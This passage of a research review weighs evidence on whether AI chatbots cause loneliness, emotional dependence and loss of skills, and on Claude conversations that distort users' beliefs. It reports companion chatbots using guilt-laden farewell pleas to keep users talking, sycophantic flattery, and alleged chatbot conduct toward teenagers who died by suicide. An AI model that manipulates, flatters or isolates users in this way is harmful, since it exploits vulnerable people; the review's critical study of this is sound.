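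The chatbot users felt better after each session, but there is no sign that they started the next day less lonely than they would have been without it. Over the week, loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and 1.4 points a day in the group without one, perhaps because people found the daily questions caring.

This pattern could be a harmless comfort or the beginning of dependence. Someone who enjoys phoning her sister every evening also has to call again the next day. A week is too short to tell whether people would find the conversations hard to give up or drop other activities to make room for them.

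### Several weeks of assigned use

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing *New York Times* word games, which are also solitary. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", measured by questions about friendships, family and community.

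The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so a simple comparison at the end could reliably detect only an effect size of about 0.45 or more. That is nearly twice the relief that De Freitas and colleagues found after a single session, and the trial could easily have missed a smaller harm or benefit.

The groups did differ in one way: after one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. In the first week, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for the other group. The gap had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the difference as a wish to connect with other people, but the questions did not ask whose company people wanted.

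People who saw Replika as more humanlike were also more likely to say it had affected their relationships, usually for the better. Yet their social health scores were no different. They may have been wrong about the effect, or it may have been too small for the questionnaire to detect.

Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 62% had continued with the word games and 22% with Replika. By then, 26 were still playing and only six were still chatting. This counts against the idea that Replika is hard to leave. But games with a new puzzle every day are a demanding comparison, and the participants had signed up for a paid study rather than gone looking for a companion. Six continuing users are also too few to show how often continued use turns into dependence.

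A much larger trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which employed four of the eleven authors. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to type to the chatbot or to speak with a version that had a neutral or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

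None of these assignments significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. After a month, people told to discuss private matters with an engaging voice were, on average, not measurably more dependent than people told to type about impersonal ones. An engaging voice and private subject matter therefore do not seem to be enough to make most people dependent within a month.

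The March 2025 version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported more change. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. Either change might have happened without ChatGPT. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, loneliness fell even among people who had no chatbot.

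Participants could talk to ChatGPT for longer than five minutes if they wished, and those who used it more did slightly worse on the measured outcomes, whichever type of conversation they had. But a man whose partner moves out in the second week may talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night and also be lonelier by the end of the month. The heavy use could be making him lonelier, or it could be comforting him after the breakup.

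People can become attached to a chatbot without becoming dependent on it. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2025 trial by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people spent at least ten minutes a day talking to a general chatbot about emotional matters, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. After five weeks, the first group was more attached to the chatbot but no more dependent on it. They also liked spending time with other people more than they had before.

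Some trials have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review of research on bonds with chatbots, describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students without one and felt more connected to their university. It also describes a trial in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may account for some of the difference. A chatbot could therefore help someone who has nobody to text, but leave someone else worse off if it replaces contact with a person.

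The clearest sign of harm from assigned use is still Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of sycophantic AI, which left participants less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Flattery is a plausible reason this trial found harm, but not a certain one, because the trials differ in many ways.

### A year of use that people chose

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. This let them test separately whether people who began using chatbots more for company later became lonelier, and whether people who became lonelier later used chatbots more.

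The answer depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is intuitive that lonelier people turn to AI, but more surprising that this may make them even lonelier. The evidence for the second claim comes from the single question. One question can pick up a passing bad spell that a steadier measure would miss, but a single answer is also more prone to error. A large and lasting effect should have appeared on both measures. PsyPost notes that the study was also observational and relied on self-reports.

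In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who were already using Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They asked participants how large a part chatbots played in their daily lives, how far they treated chatbots as companions, how much they confided in them, and how well their lives were going.

Zhang and colleagues found that chatbot use at the start of the study did not directly predict well-being a year later, after controlling for initial well-being and later use. They did find an indirect link. People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still be heavy users a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower well-being. Through this link, early use one standard deviation above average predicted later well-being only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower.

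The second half of that route compares use and well-being measured in the same survey, so it cannot show which came first. The paper's explanation, that chatbots replace human company, has the same problem. Heavier users at the end of the study spent less time with other people in person (a coefficient of −0.17 for intensity of use), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.02. But Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it had fallen.

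Zhang and colleagues also lost 63% of their sample, mostly because people had left the survey platform. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can show what happened to the missing people. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots, so regular users can often give them up.

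Another study from the same Stanford lab, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, looked at what people tell their chatbots. People with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, which appears to summarize the same research, reports a correlation of −0.47 between well-being and using chatbots mainly for companionship.

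A correlation that strong would account for 22% of the variation in well-being, far more than anything in the year-long study. The reported figure may instead be an average difference between two groups of users, which would be less striking. Either way, it does not show that confiding in a chatbot lowers well-being, because people with few friends have more reason to confide in one.

People can also bond with an AI and remain about as lonely as before. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Feelings of care, closeness and belonging rose steadily from the first group to the last, but loneliness differed only a little. The data come from a single survey, but the pattern fits the week-long experiment. Chatbot users in that experiment felt better after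 each conversation, but from day to day they became no less lonely than people without a chatbot.

### Signs of dependence in conversations

Emotional dependence is different from loneliness and low well-being. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 114 Replika and Character.AI conversations donated by 110 adults, excluding those that were only role-play. They treated reliance as excessive when it became compulsive, crowded out other relationships or reduced a person's autonomy. The signs they looked for included repeatedly seeking support, expecting the AI to provide care, and losing confidence in one's own judgment.

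At least one such sign appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in only about 10% of users' messages. Harm was visible in 12 conversations (10.5%). No single behaviour reliably went with harm, which seemed to depend more on several signs occurring together, such as distress in someone with little other support.

The 63% is not an estimate of how many users are dependent, because someone who asks for comfort on several bad evenings may show one of these signs and still be able to stop easily. The 12 conversations could understate harm, because a transcript shows what people tell the chatbot but not whether they have stopped answering their friends' calls. People who agree to donate their conversations may also differ from those who refuse.

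### Does design produce the bond?

Developers can make a chatbot much more comforting without changing the underlying model. De Freitas and colleagues gave one model three different sets of instructions and randomly assigned 1,381 people to the resulting chatbots. The first was a caring companion called Jessie, the second was a formal assistant that gave no emotional responses, and the third could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and help with grammar.

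After 15 minutes, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the assistant, but did not fall with the third chatbot. People also felt more "heard" by Jessie, rating it 71 out of 100 on this measure and the assistant 25. The assistant was colder than the ones most people use, so the gap between a companion app and ordinary ChatGPT is probably smaller. The experiment shows that design affects comfort, but it was too short to show whether greater comfort leads to dependence. Fang and colleagues found no such effect when they varied the voice and the topic for a month.

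Design that works against a user's wishes is easier to recognise when the user is trying to leave. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms. All five used emotionally manipulative replies when people said goodbye. One chatbot wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described grabbing the user's wrist to stop them leaving. In an experiment on members of the general public, such replies significantly increased engagement.

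De Freitas thinks these pleas work because they appeal to a wish to give care as well as a wish to receive it. A man who opens the app because he is sad may stay because the companion now seems sad too. If this is right, the pleas should work better on people who are already attached. Researchers could test that by having some people talk to a companion with memory for several weeks, having others start with a new one, and then giving both groups the same plea when they say goodbye.

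The farewell experiment is good evidence that companies can prolong conversations that people have decided to end. But some people may have stayed out of curiosity, or to object to the wrist-grabbing. A few extra messages don't show dependence, and nobody has shown that people who receive such pleas for months find it harder to give up the app.

Changes to a product provide a different kind of evidence. Boles reports that De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates: Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which many users found colder than the previous model.

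The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide". Using these words doesn't establish a diagnosis, and forum users are not typical.

Each update reached many users at once, so coincidences in their private lives cannot explain the sudden change, and the companies' decisions very probably caused the distress. This does not show that the companies' design created the bond, since lonely people may have brought most of the need with them. Replika users reacted more strongly, which fits either explanation because the app is built for intimacy and attracts people who want it. The lack of warning may also have contributed, since Replika's change came abruptly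 while OpenAI had announced its change in advance.

The same difficulty arises with a survey in De Freitas's review. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. De Freitas argues that people's bonds with companions show all the signs of attachment, though the review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found the evidence insufficient. De Freitas told Boles he suspects that users' circumstances and the apps' design both contribute to users' grief.

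### When ordinary help turns into emotional support

People can come to depend on an AI for emotional support without looking for a companion. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a worker might ask an assistant to help with a tense email and, while explaining the problem, complain about a colleague. The assistant replies with sympathy as well as a draft. If this helps more than he expected, and since the assistant is available at two in the morning when his friends are asleep, he may go to it first the next time he is upset, even if he has no email to write.

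Shi and colleagues report that about a quarter of AI users in a national US survey had turned to AI for emotional support, but company reports put such support at only about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude. The figures are compatible because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of interactions. Someone who mostly asks about recipes and spreadsheets is included in the quarter after a single conversation about a break-up.

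Other studies suggest that practical and emotional use go together. About three-quarters of the people in Sahandi and Banks's sample named a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion, while a fifth named a dedicated companion app. Those with the closest bonds valued practical help no less than the others did. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for their initial companionship use. A bond can therefore grow out of frequent use, though people who will later want a companion may also use chatbots more from the start.

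The most direct evidence comes from the trial of 981 ChatGPT users. Before and after the month, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi and colleagues report these changes:

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal issues | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Anything | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Impersonal subjects | Little change | Little change |

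The study assigned conversation topics at random, so this is better evidence of cause than the finding that heavy users did worse. Talking to ChatGPT about personal issues for five minutes a day seems to make people report being more willing to do it again. But the assigned topic had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others or on their dependence on the AI.

Shi and colleagues see the change in preference as an early step that makes it harder to return to human support. The change may also be ordinary learning. Someone who finds that ChatGPT gives sensible advice about a row with her mother has good reason to ask it again. But she would lose something if she stopped discussing such things with her brother and they drifted apart, which might take years. Because people get so much emotional support from general assistants, Shi and colleagues want laws on companion apps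 to cover those assistants too.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are trying to find the point at which a relationship with a chatbot becomes dangerous. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that many users of general chatbots turn to them for social and emotional support within a few days. Because the researchers have little access to private conversations, they are studying documents from court cases about alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Court documents can show how a relationship changed from week to week, which surveys rarely do. But they cover only cases that went badly, so they cannot show how many similar relationships did no harm.

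Two families have described such relationships publicly after the death of a child. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family testified to the US Senate that the chatbot had presented itself as his truest confidant and claimed to know him more deeply than his brother did. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, his mother alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from offline activities.

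These are the families' accounts. Chat records can show what the software wrote to each boy, but not whether he would have lived if he had never used it. If the accounts are accurate, they describe the most serious kind of dependence, in which a chatbot encouraged a vulnerable teenager not to tell anyone else about his distress. The trials described here recruited adults and measured averages, so they provide almost no evidence about how often this happens.

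### Which way the cause runs

Results from Folk and Dunn's broader measure suggest that loneliness leads people to chatbots, while results from their single question suggest that chatbots make people lonelier. The change in ChatGPT users' preferences and the effect of manipulative farewells also suggest that chatbots themselves affect users, because researchers assigned the conversations, but neither effect amounts to dependence. People who choose heavy use have lower well-being, which could be a cause or a result of that use.

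The short trials and the long surveys can also both be right. Suppose that each conversation lowers a woman's loneliness by 6 points for the evening, but that she also sees her friends slightly less, so her usual level of loneliness rises by 0.05 points a week. After three weeks it has risen by 0.15 points, which none of these trials could have detected. After a year it has risen by 2.6 points, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which a large survey might detect. Every conversation still makes her feel better, so she has no reason to suspect the chatbot. The weekly rise of 0.05 points is invented, and the real change could be zero or an improvement.

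The trials and surveys also cover different people. Most trial participants talked to a chatbot for five to fifteen minutes a day because researchers were paying them. The people in Zhang and colleagues' survey had sought out Character.AI, and half had already used it for more than a year when the survey began. A chatbot could therefore have little effect on the trial participants and still harm some of the survey respondents.

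To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to recruit adults who have just decided to try a companion app and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would use the app as sold. Another would use a version with the same model and memory that encourages users to see friends and doesn't plead with them to stay. The researchers would pay the third group to spend a year without companion chatbots and without using general assistants for company. Every month, they would measure loneliness, time with other people and failed attempts to cut down. At the end, they would ask the app users whether they wanted to stop, and track what happened to those who tried.

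If the apps only attract lonely people, the three groups should be about equally lonely after a year, even if the loneliest people in each app group use the app most. If the apps make people lonelier, the paid group should be less lonely than the others. Difficulty stopping would be direct evidence of dependence. If it were more common with the app as sold than with the gentler version, the design would be responsible.

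Each group would need about 1,570 people to finish the trial for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations. That number would also be enough to detect a rise in dependence from 2% of users to 4%. If people dropped out at the same rate as in Zhang and colleagues' study, each group would have to start with more than 4,200. The researchers would also have to exclude children and anyone at risk of suicide, so even this trial could not show how often companion chatbots endanger the people critics worry about most.

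## Does help from an assistant leave people less able on their own?

People who have just had answers from an assistant tend to do slightly worse on their own than people who had no assistant, at least when they are tested within minutes. Any permanent loss of ability is much less certain.

The clearest trials are in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems online, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Participants knew they would have to do some problems without the assistant, but not which ones. It disappeared without warning after the twelfth problem,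 and they did the last three alone. The control group did all 15 alone.

Pay did not depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The second experiment repeated the first with a short test at the start, and the third used reading questions instead of fractions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems of each experiment, when nobody had help.

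| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control | Effect size | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The gap measured in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. The control group lost 43 of its 163 members, while the AI group lost only 6 of 191. If everyone dropped would have solved 20% of the last three problems, including them would lower the control group's average to 60% and the AI group's to 56%, removing most of the gap. The 20% is invented, but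 it shows how much the exclusions could matter.

The second experiment fixed this. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped people who got all three wrong or failed an attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, which was taken away when the AI group lost the assistant. The AI group still did worse, by six problems in every hundred. The rise in skipping was small enough to be due to chance, so this experiment supports the claim about performance better than the claim about persistence.

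Even the smaller gap may not be entirely due to the assistant. The instructions encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper and take their time. One of the last three problems had also appeared earlier, which would have helped anyone who remembered working it out.

In the reading experiment, participants read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how one author would answer the other. After five questions with the assistant, people were again less accurate without it. They also skipped more questions, with any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. The loss therefore extends beyond arithmetic, though this was the smallest of the three experiments.

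Liu and colleagues suggest that after several instant answers, ordinary effort starts to feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do. A more mundane explanation is that the control group had had more practice. Another is that participants who had just lost the assistant, and would be paid the same regardless, saw little reason to work through three more fraction problems. In that case, they would have temporarily lost some patience but no ability.

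### Answers, hints and the people who ask for them

In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers solved 65% of the last three problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. These results suggest, but do not prove, that hints are harmless and answers are not.

But people chose what to ask for. Those who wanted answers may have been more bored or rushed, and would have done worse on the last problems anyway. The groups scored similarly on the three easy problems at the start, but easy problems cannot show who will lose patience by the twelfth. The remaining 12% of the AI group, who said they had not used the assistant, solved 89%, while the control group, who also worked alone, solved only 77%. Neither group used the assistant, so it can hardly explain the 12-point gap.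 The people who ignored it must have been unusually able or determined.

A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues gives better evidence for hints because it controlled which kind of help pupils received. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skills, reports that nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, and those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor got practice grades 48% higher than the control group. In a later exam without the tutor, their grades were 17% lower than the control group's. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss, according to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026).

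An assistant can also let users decide how much help to ask for, and help them decide better. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this on 704 British adults, using fraction problems like those of Liu and colleagues. Their assistant offered guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer. After each practice problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. The message did not tell them to ask for less help. The researchers call these messages metacognitive feedback because they prompt people to think about their own thinking.

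People who got the feedback asked for the full answer on about 12% of the practice problems, compared with about 16% for people who had the assistant without feedback. The feedback group then solved about 65% of the test problems alone, compared with about 60% for the other group. Maier and colleagues had decided in advance to test only for an improvement, and both results are statistically significant by that standard. The improvement in test scores falls just short of significance by the usual standard, which allows for a change in either direction.

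Offering more points to people who asked for less help made them consult the assistant less often, but their test scores did not improve. This suggests that what people ask for matters more than how often they ask, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the points.

The same trial casts some doubt on whether having the assistant left people less able on their own. People who had the assistant without feedback or the points scheme solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people who had no assistant. This gap could easily be chance, though the data are also compatible with a loss of six percentage points. Maier and colleagues point out that fewer than 40% of the people who had only the assistant ever asked it for a full answer. They had also told participants beforehand that the test would measure what they could do alone, which gave people a reason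 to practise. The feedback brought people to about the level of those who had no assistant, so at best it prevented a loss that this trial could not clearly detect.

Help may also slow learning without reversing it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 American graduates puzzles that required arranging six objects using five clues. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, some participants could give up a fraction of a point to learn where one object belonged. The assistant was simulated and always right, which ruled out bad advice but made it very unlike a chatbot.

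Everyone did the first and last puzzles without help, and all three groups got faster from the first to the last. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group that was never offered help, 1.66 in the group offered higher-priced help and 1.32 in the group offered lower-priced help. The difference between the no-help and lower-price groups is weak evidence, because it passes only a lenient statistical test. At the end, the groups were equally accurate, but the lower-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-help group.

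Wu and colleagues also found that people who asked for help did worse later than people who did not, and that those who spent more time reasoning alone improved more. These comparisons have the same weakness as the one between answers and hints. Someone who finds the puzzles hard is more likely to ask for help and to be slow at the end.

### When people keep some of the benefit

Not every trial finds a loss of ability. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Those with an assistant wrote much better replies. Everyone then answered questions without it, including one about the root cause of the problem. People who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better (effect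 size 0.17).

But the questions were about the problem participants had just worked on. Someone could remember the cause because the assistant had pointed it out, and still be no better at diagnosing a different problem. The trial shows that people can learn something from an assistant's work, but it doesn't show that they learned to do the work themselves.

A cover-letter experiment comes closer to showing that. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes how people practised with an AI tool that showed them high-quality examples. They put in less effort while practising, but later wrote better letters on their own than people who had used web search or received personal feedback from human editors. A good example can teach someone what to aim for, whereas the answer to a fraction problem teaches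 very little about how to solve the next one.

### Programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill that people use at work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half could ask an assistant that could write the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without help.

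The programmers with the assistant scored about 50% on the quiz, and the others about 67% (an effect size of 0.74). With so few people, the true effect size could be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to it. Shen did the research in a programme run by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, though the result does little to promote the company's assistant.

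The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns of use. The four people who had the assistant write everything scored 39% on average. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and were nearly as quick. The two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it to explain averaged 86%, the highest of any group. These groups are far too small to show which way of working is best, and participants again chose their own.

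The study tested learning, not whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. It used a chat assistant that responded only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that do the whole job, because writing questions for a chat assistant takes some thought.

Keeping a control group away from AI is also becoming difficult. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. If researchers don't notice this, a trial will underestimate any effect of AI help, because both groups received it.

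### Doctors looking for polyps

The best-known evidence that experts lose an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

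*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that doctors working without AI software found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is six fewer patients in every hundred, with a plausible range of about two to ten. If the software caused the drop, some patients left with growths that their doctor would have spotted had the colonoscopy taken place a few months earlier.

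But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use the software. Patients examined without it in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, perhaps because doctors used the software on those they thought most likely to have them. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that changed over those months. In a passage quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues conclude only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

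A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
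|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than before.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to mark polyps may look less carefully on a day without it, but start looking carefully again once it is permanently removed. If so, the Polish result shows a real danger for patients but not a lasting loss of skill. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, since it did not help them find more polyps.

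The Norwegian trial had no group of doctors who went without the software throughout. The less experienced doctors had nearly two years of practice during the study and should have improved anyway, which could hide some deskilling. Three of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. A three-year Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal commentary, calls that study "a reassuring signal", but three years of experience could also have hidden a loss of skill.

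### The brain-recording study

News stories about AI and thinking often cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who used electrodes on the scalp (EEG) to record people's brain activity as they wrote essays. They split 54 people into groups that used ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on AI use, reports that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. It adds that some effects lingered when they later wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

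The recordings cannot support such a large claim. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 people. Only 18 took part in the last session, the one relevant to lasting effects. In the analysis, a "significant connection" meant one that was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of them does not measure how hard anyone's brain was working. The original paper also reports in one place that former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, and in another place the opposite.

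The memory result is the most believable but also the least surprising, since people remember less of an essay they did not write. It does not show that they have become worse at writing essays.

### If the assistant is always there

Some of these losses may not matter. An adult who never does fractions without a phone loses little by getting worse at them, and defenders of the extended mind would count the phone as part of her ability. This argument works well for skills that are useful only for producing an answer, but less well for skills that people also need for other things.

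Anthropic says in its account of the programming trial that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high. Yet the programmers who had the assistant fell furthest behind the others at finding errors. Doctors have a similar problem when their software misses a polyp. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when the software was on, so they may be less likely to notice what it has missed.

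Better software weakens this argument, because it makes fewer errors and other programs can catch many of those that remain. A test can show whether code gives the right output. It is harder to test whether the code does what the customer needed, or whether advice about a tenancy dispute fails to account for something unusual about the tenant, because someone has to know enough to ask about it.

People may also lose access to the tool, as software developers in Italy did when the country temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Cruces and colleagues cite a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky which found that the productivity gap between experienced and less experienced developers then widened. This may have happened because ChatGPT had helped beginners more, rather than because it had eroded anyone's skill. Either way, a team of beginners who can do expert work only with an assistant will be in trouble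 when it fails. A day's outage is a nuisance in most office work but could be dangerous in a hospital, so it makes sense for doctors there to keep practising without the software.

The reply is weakest for people who never learned the skill in the first place. Researchers call this never-skilling, to distinguish it from losing a skill. A retired accountant who lets a chatbot do her sums still knows roughly what the total should be, but a twelve-year-old who has always copied the answers does not, and he will need fractions to learn algebra. He may also not realise that he is missing anything. According to Maier and colleagues, the students in Bastani and colleagues' experiment who had practised with the unrestricted tutor did not realise they had learned less.

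### How long the losses last

Researchers can track a loss of ability by watching people who keep using AI, or by taking the AI away and seeing how long the loss lasts. Most of the trials do very little of either. In those by Liu, Maier, Wu, and Shen and Tamkin, people had help for less than an hour and took the test in the same session. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

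A few studies cover longer periods of use. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months, the longest follow-up among these studies to measure a loss. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose, but their closed-book exam scores fell and they did worse in entrance exams, as one would expect if AI were doing the homework. However, the researchers did not assign students to use AI, and some may have taken it up just as they stopped studying for other reasons. The study also does not show whether students who gave up AI caught up again.

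*PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems ChatGPT could easily solve, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Most of the ten years came before ChatGPT and serve as a baseline, so the loss itself was tracked for less than half that time.

Evidence about what happens after people stop using an assistant is even scarcer. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates still did worse some time after AI-assisted coursework. In the Norwegian trial, colonoscopies done after the software was removed took place, on average, four to six months after those done with it, and by then the doctors showed no visible loss of ability. These results are compatible, since the undergraduates were learning something new and the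 doctors already knew how to find polyps.

Companies have records of what millions of people ask their assistants, but the records do not show what those people could do without help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this point, but does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale. A simple second test a week later, with three more fraction problems, could have helped Liu and colleagues begin to separate participants who had learned less from those who were merely annoyed at losing the assistant.

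## Do people hand over judgments they would want to keep?

A person can keep all her skills and still let an assistant decide what she believes, values or does. The woman deciding about the forest could come away with a false belief, priorities that were not her own, or a comment that did not express her view. Sharma and colleagues call these dangers reality distortion, value judgment distortion and action distortion.

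Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and actual disempowerment with a doctor and her patient. The doctor controls which drugs the patient can get and shapes what he understands about his illness, so the potential for disempowerment is always there. He is actually disempowered only if he ends up with false beliefs, or with treatment that goes against what he wants for himself. People who ask an AI assistant for advice are in a position similar to the patient's.

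### What people asked Claude to decide

The 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place in one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read them. One model set aside conversations with no bearing on the question, such as routine technical work. A stronger model rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the rating was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting the advice.

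| Kind of distortion | What counted as severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
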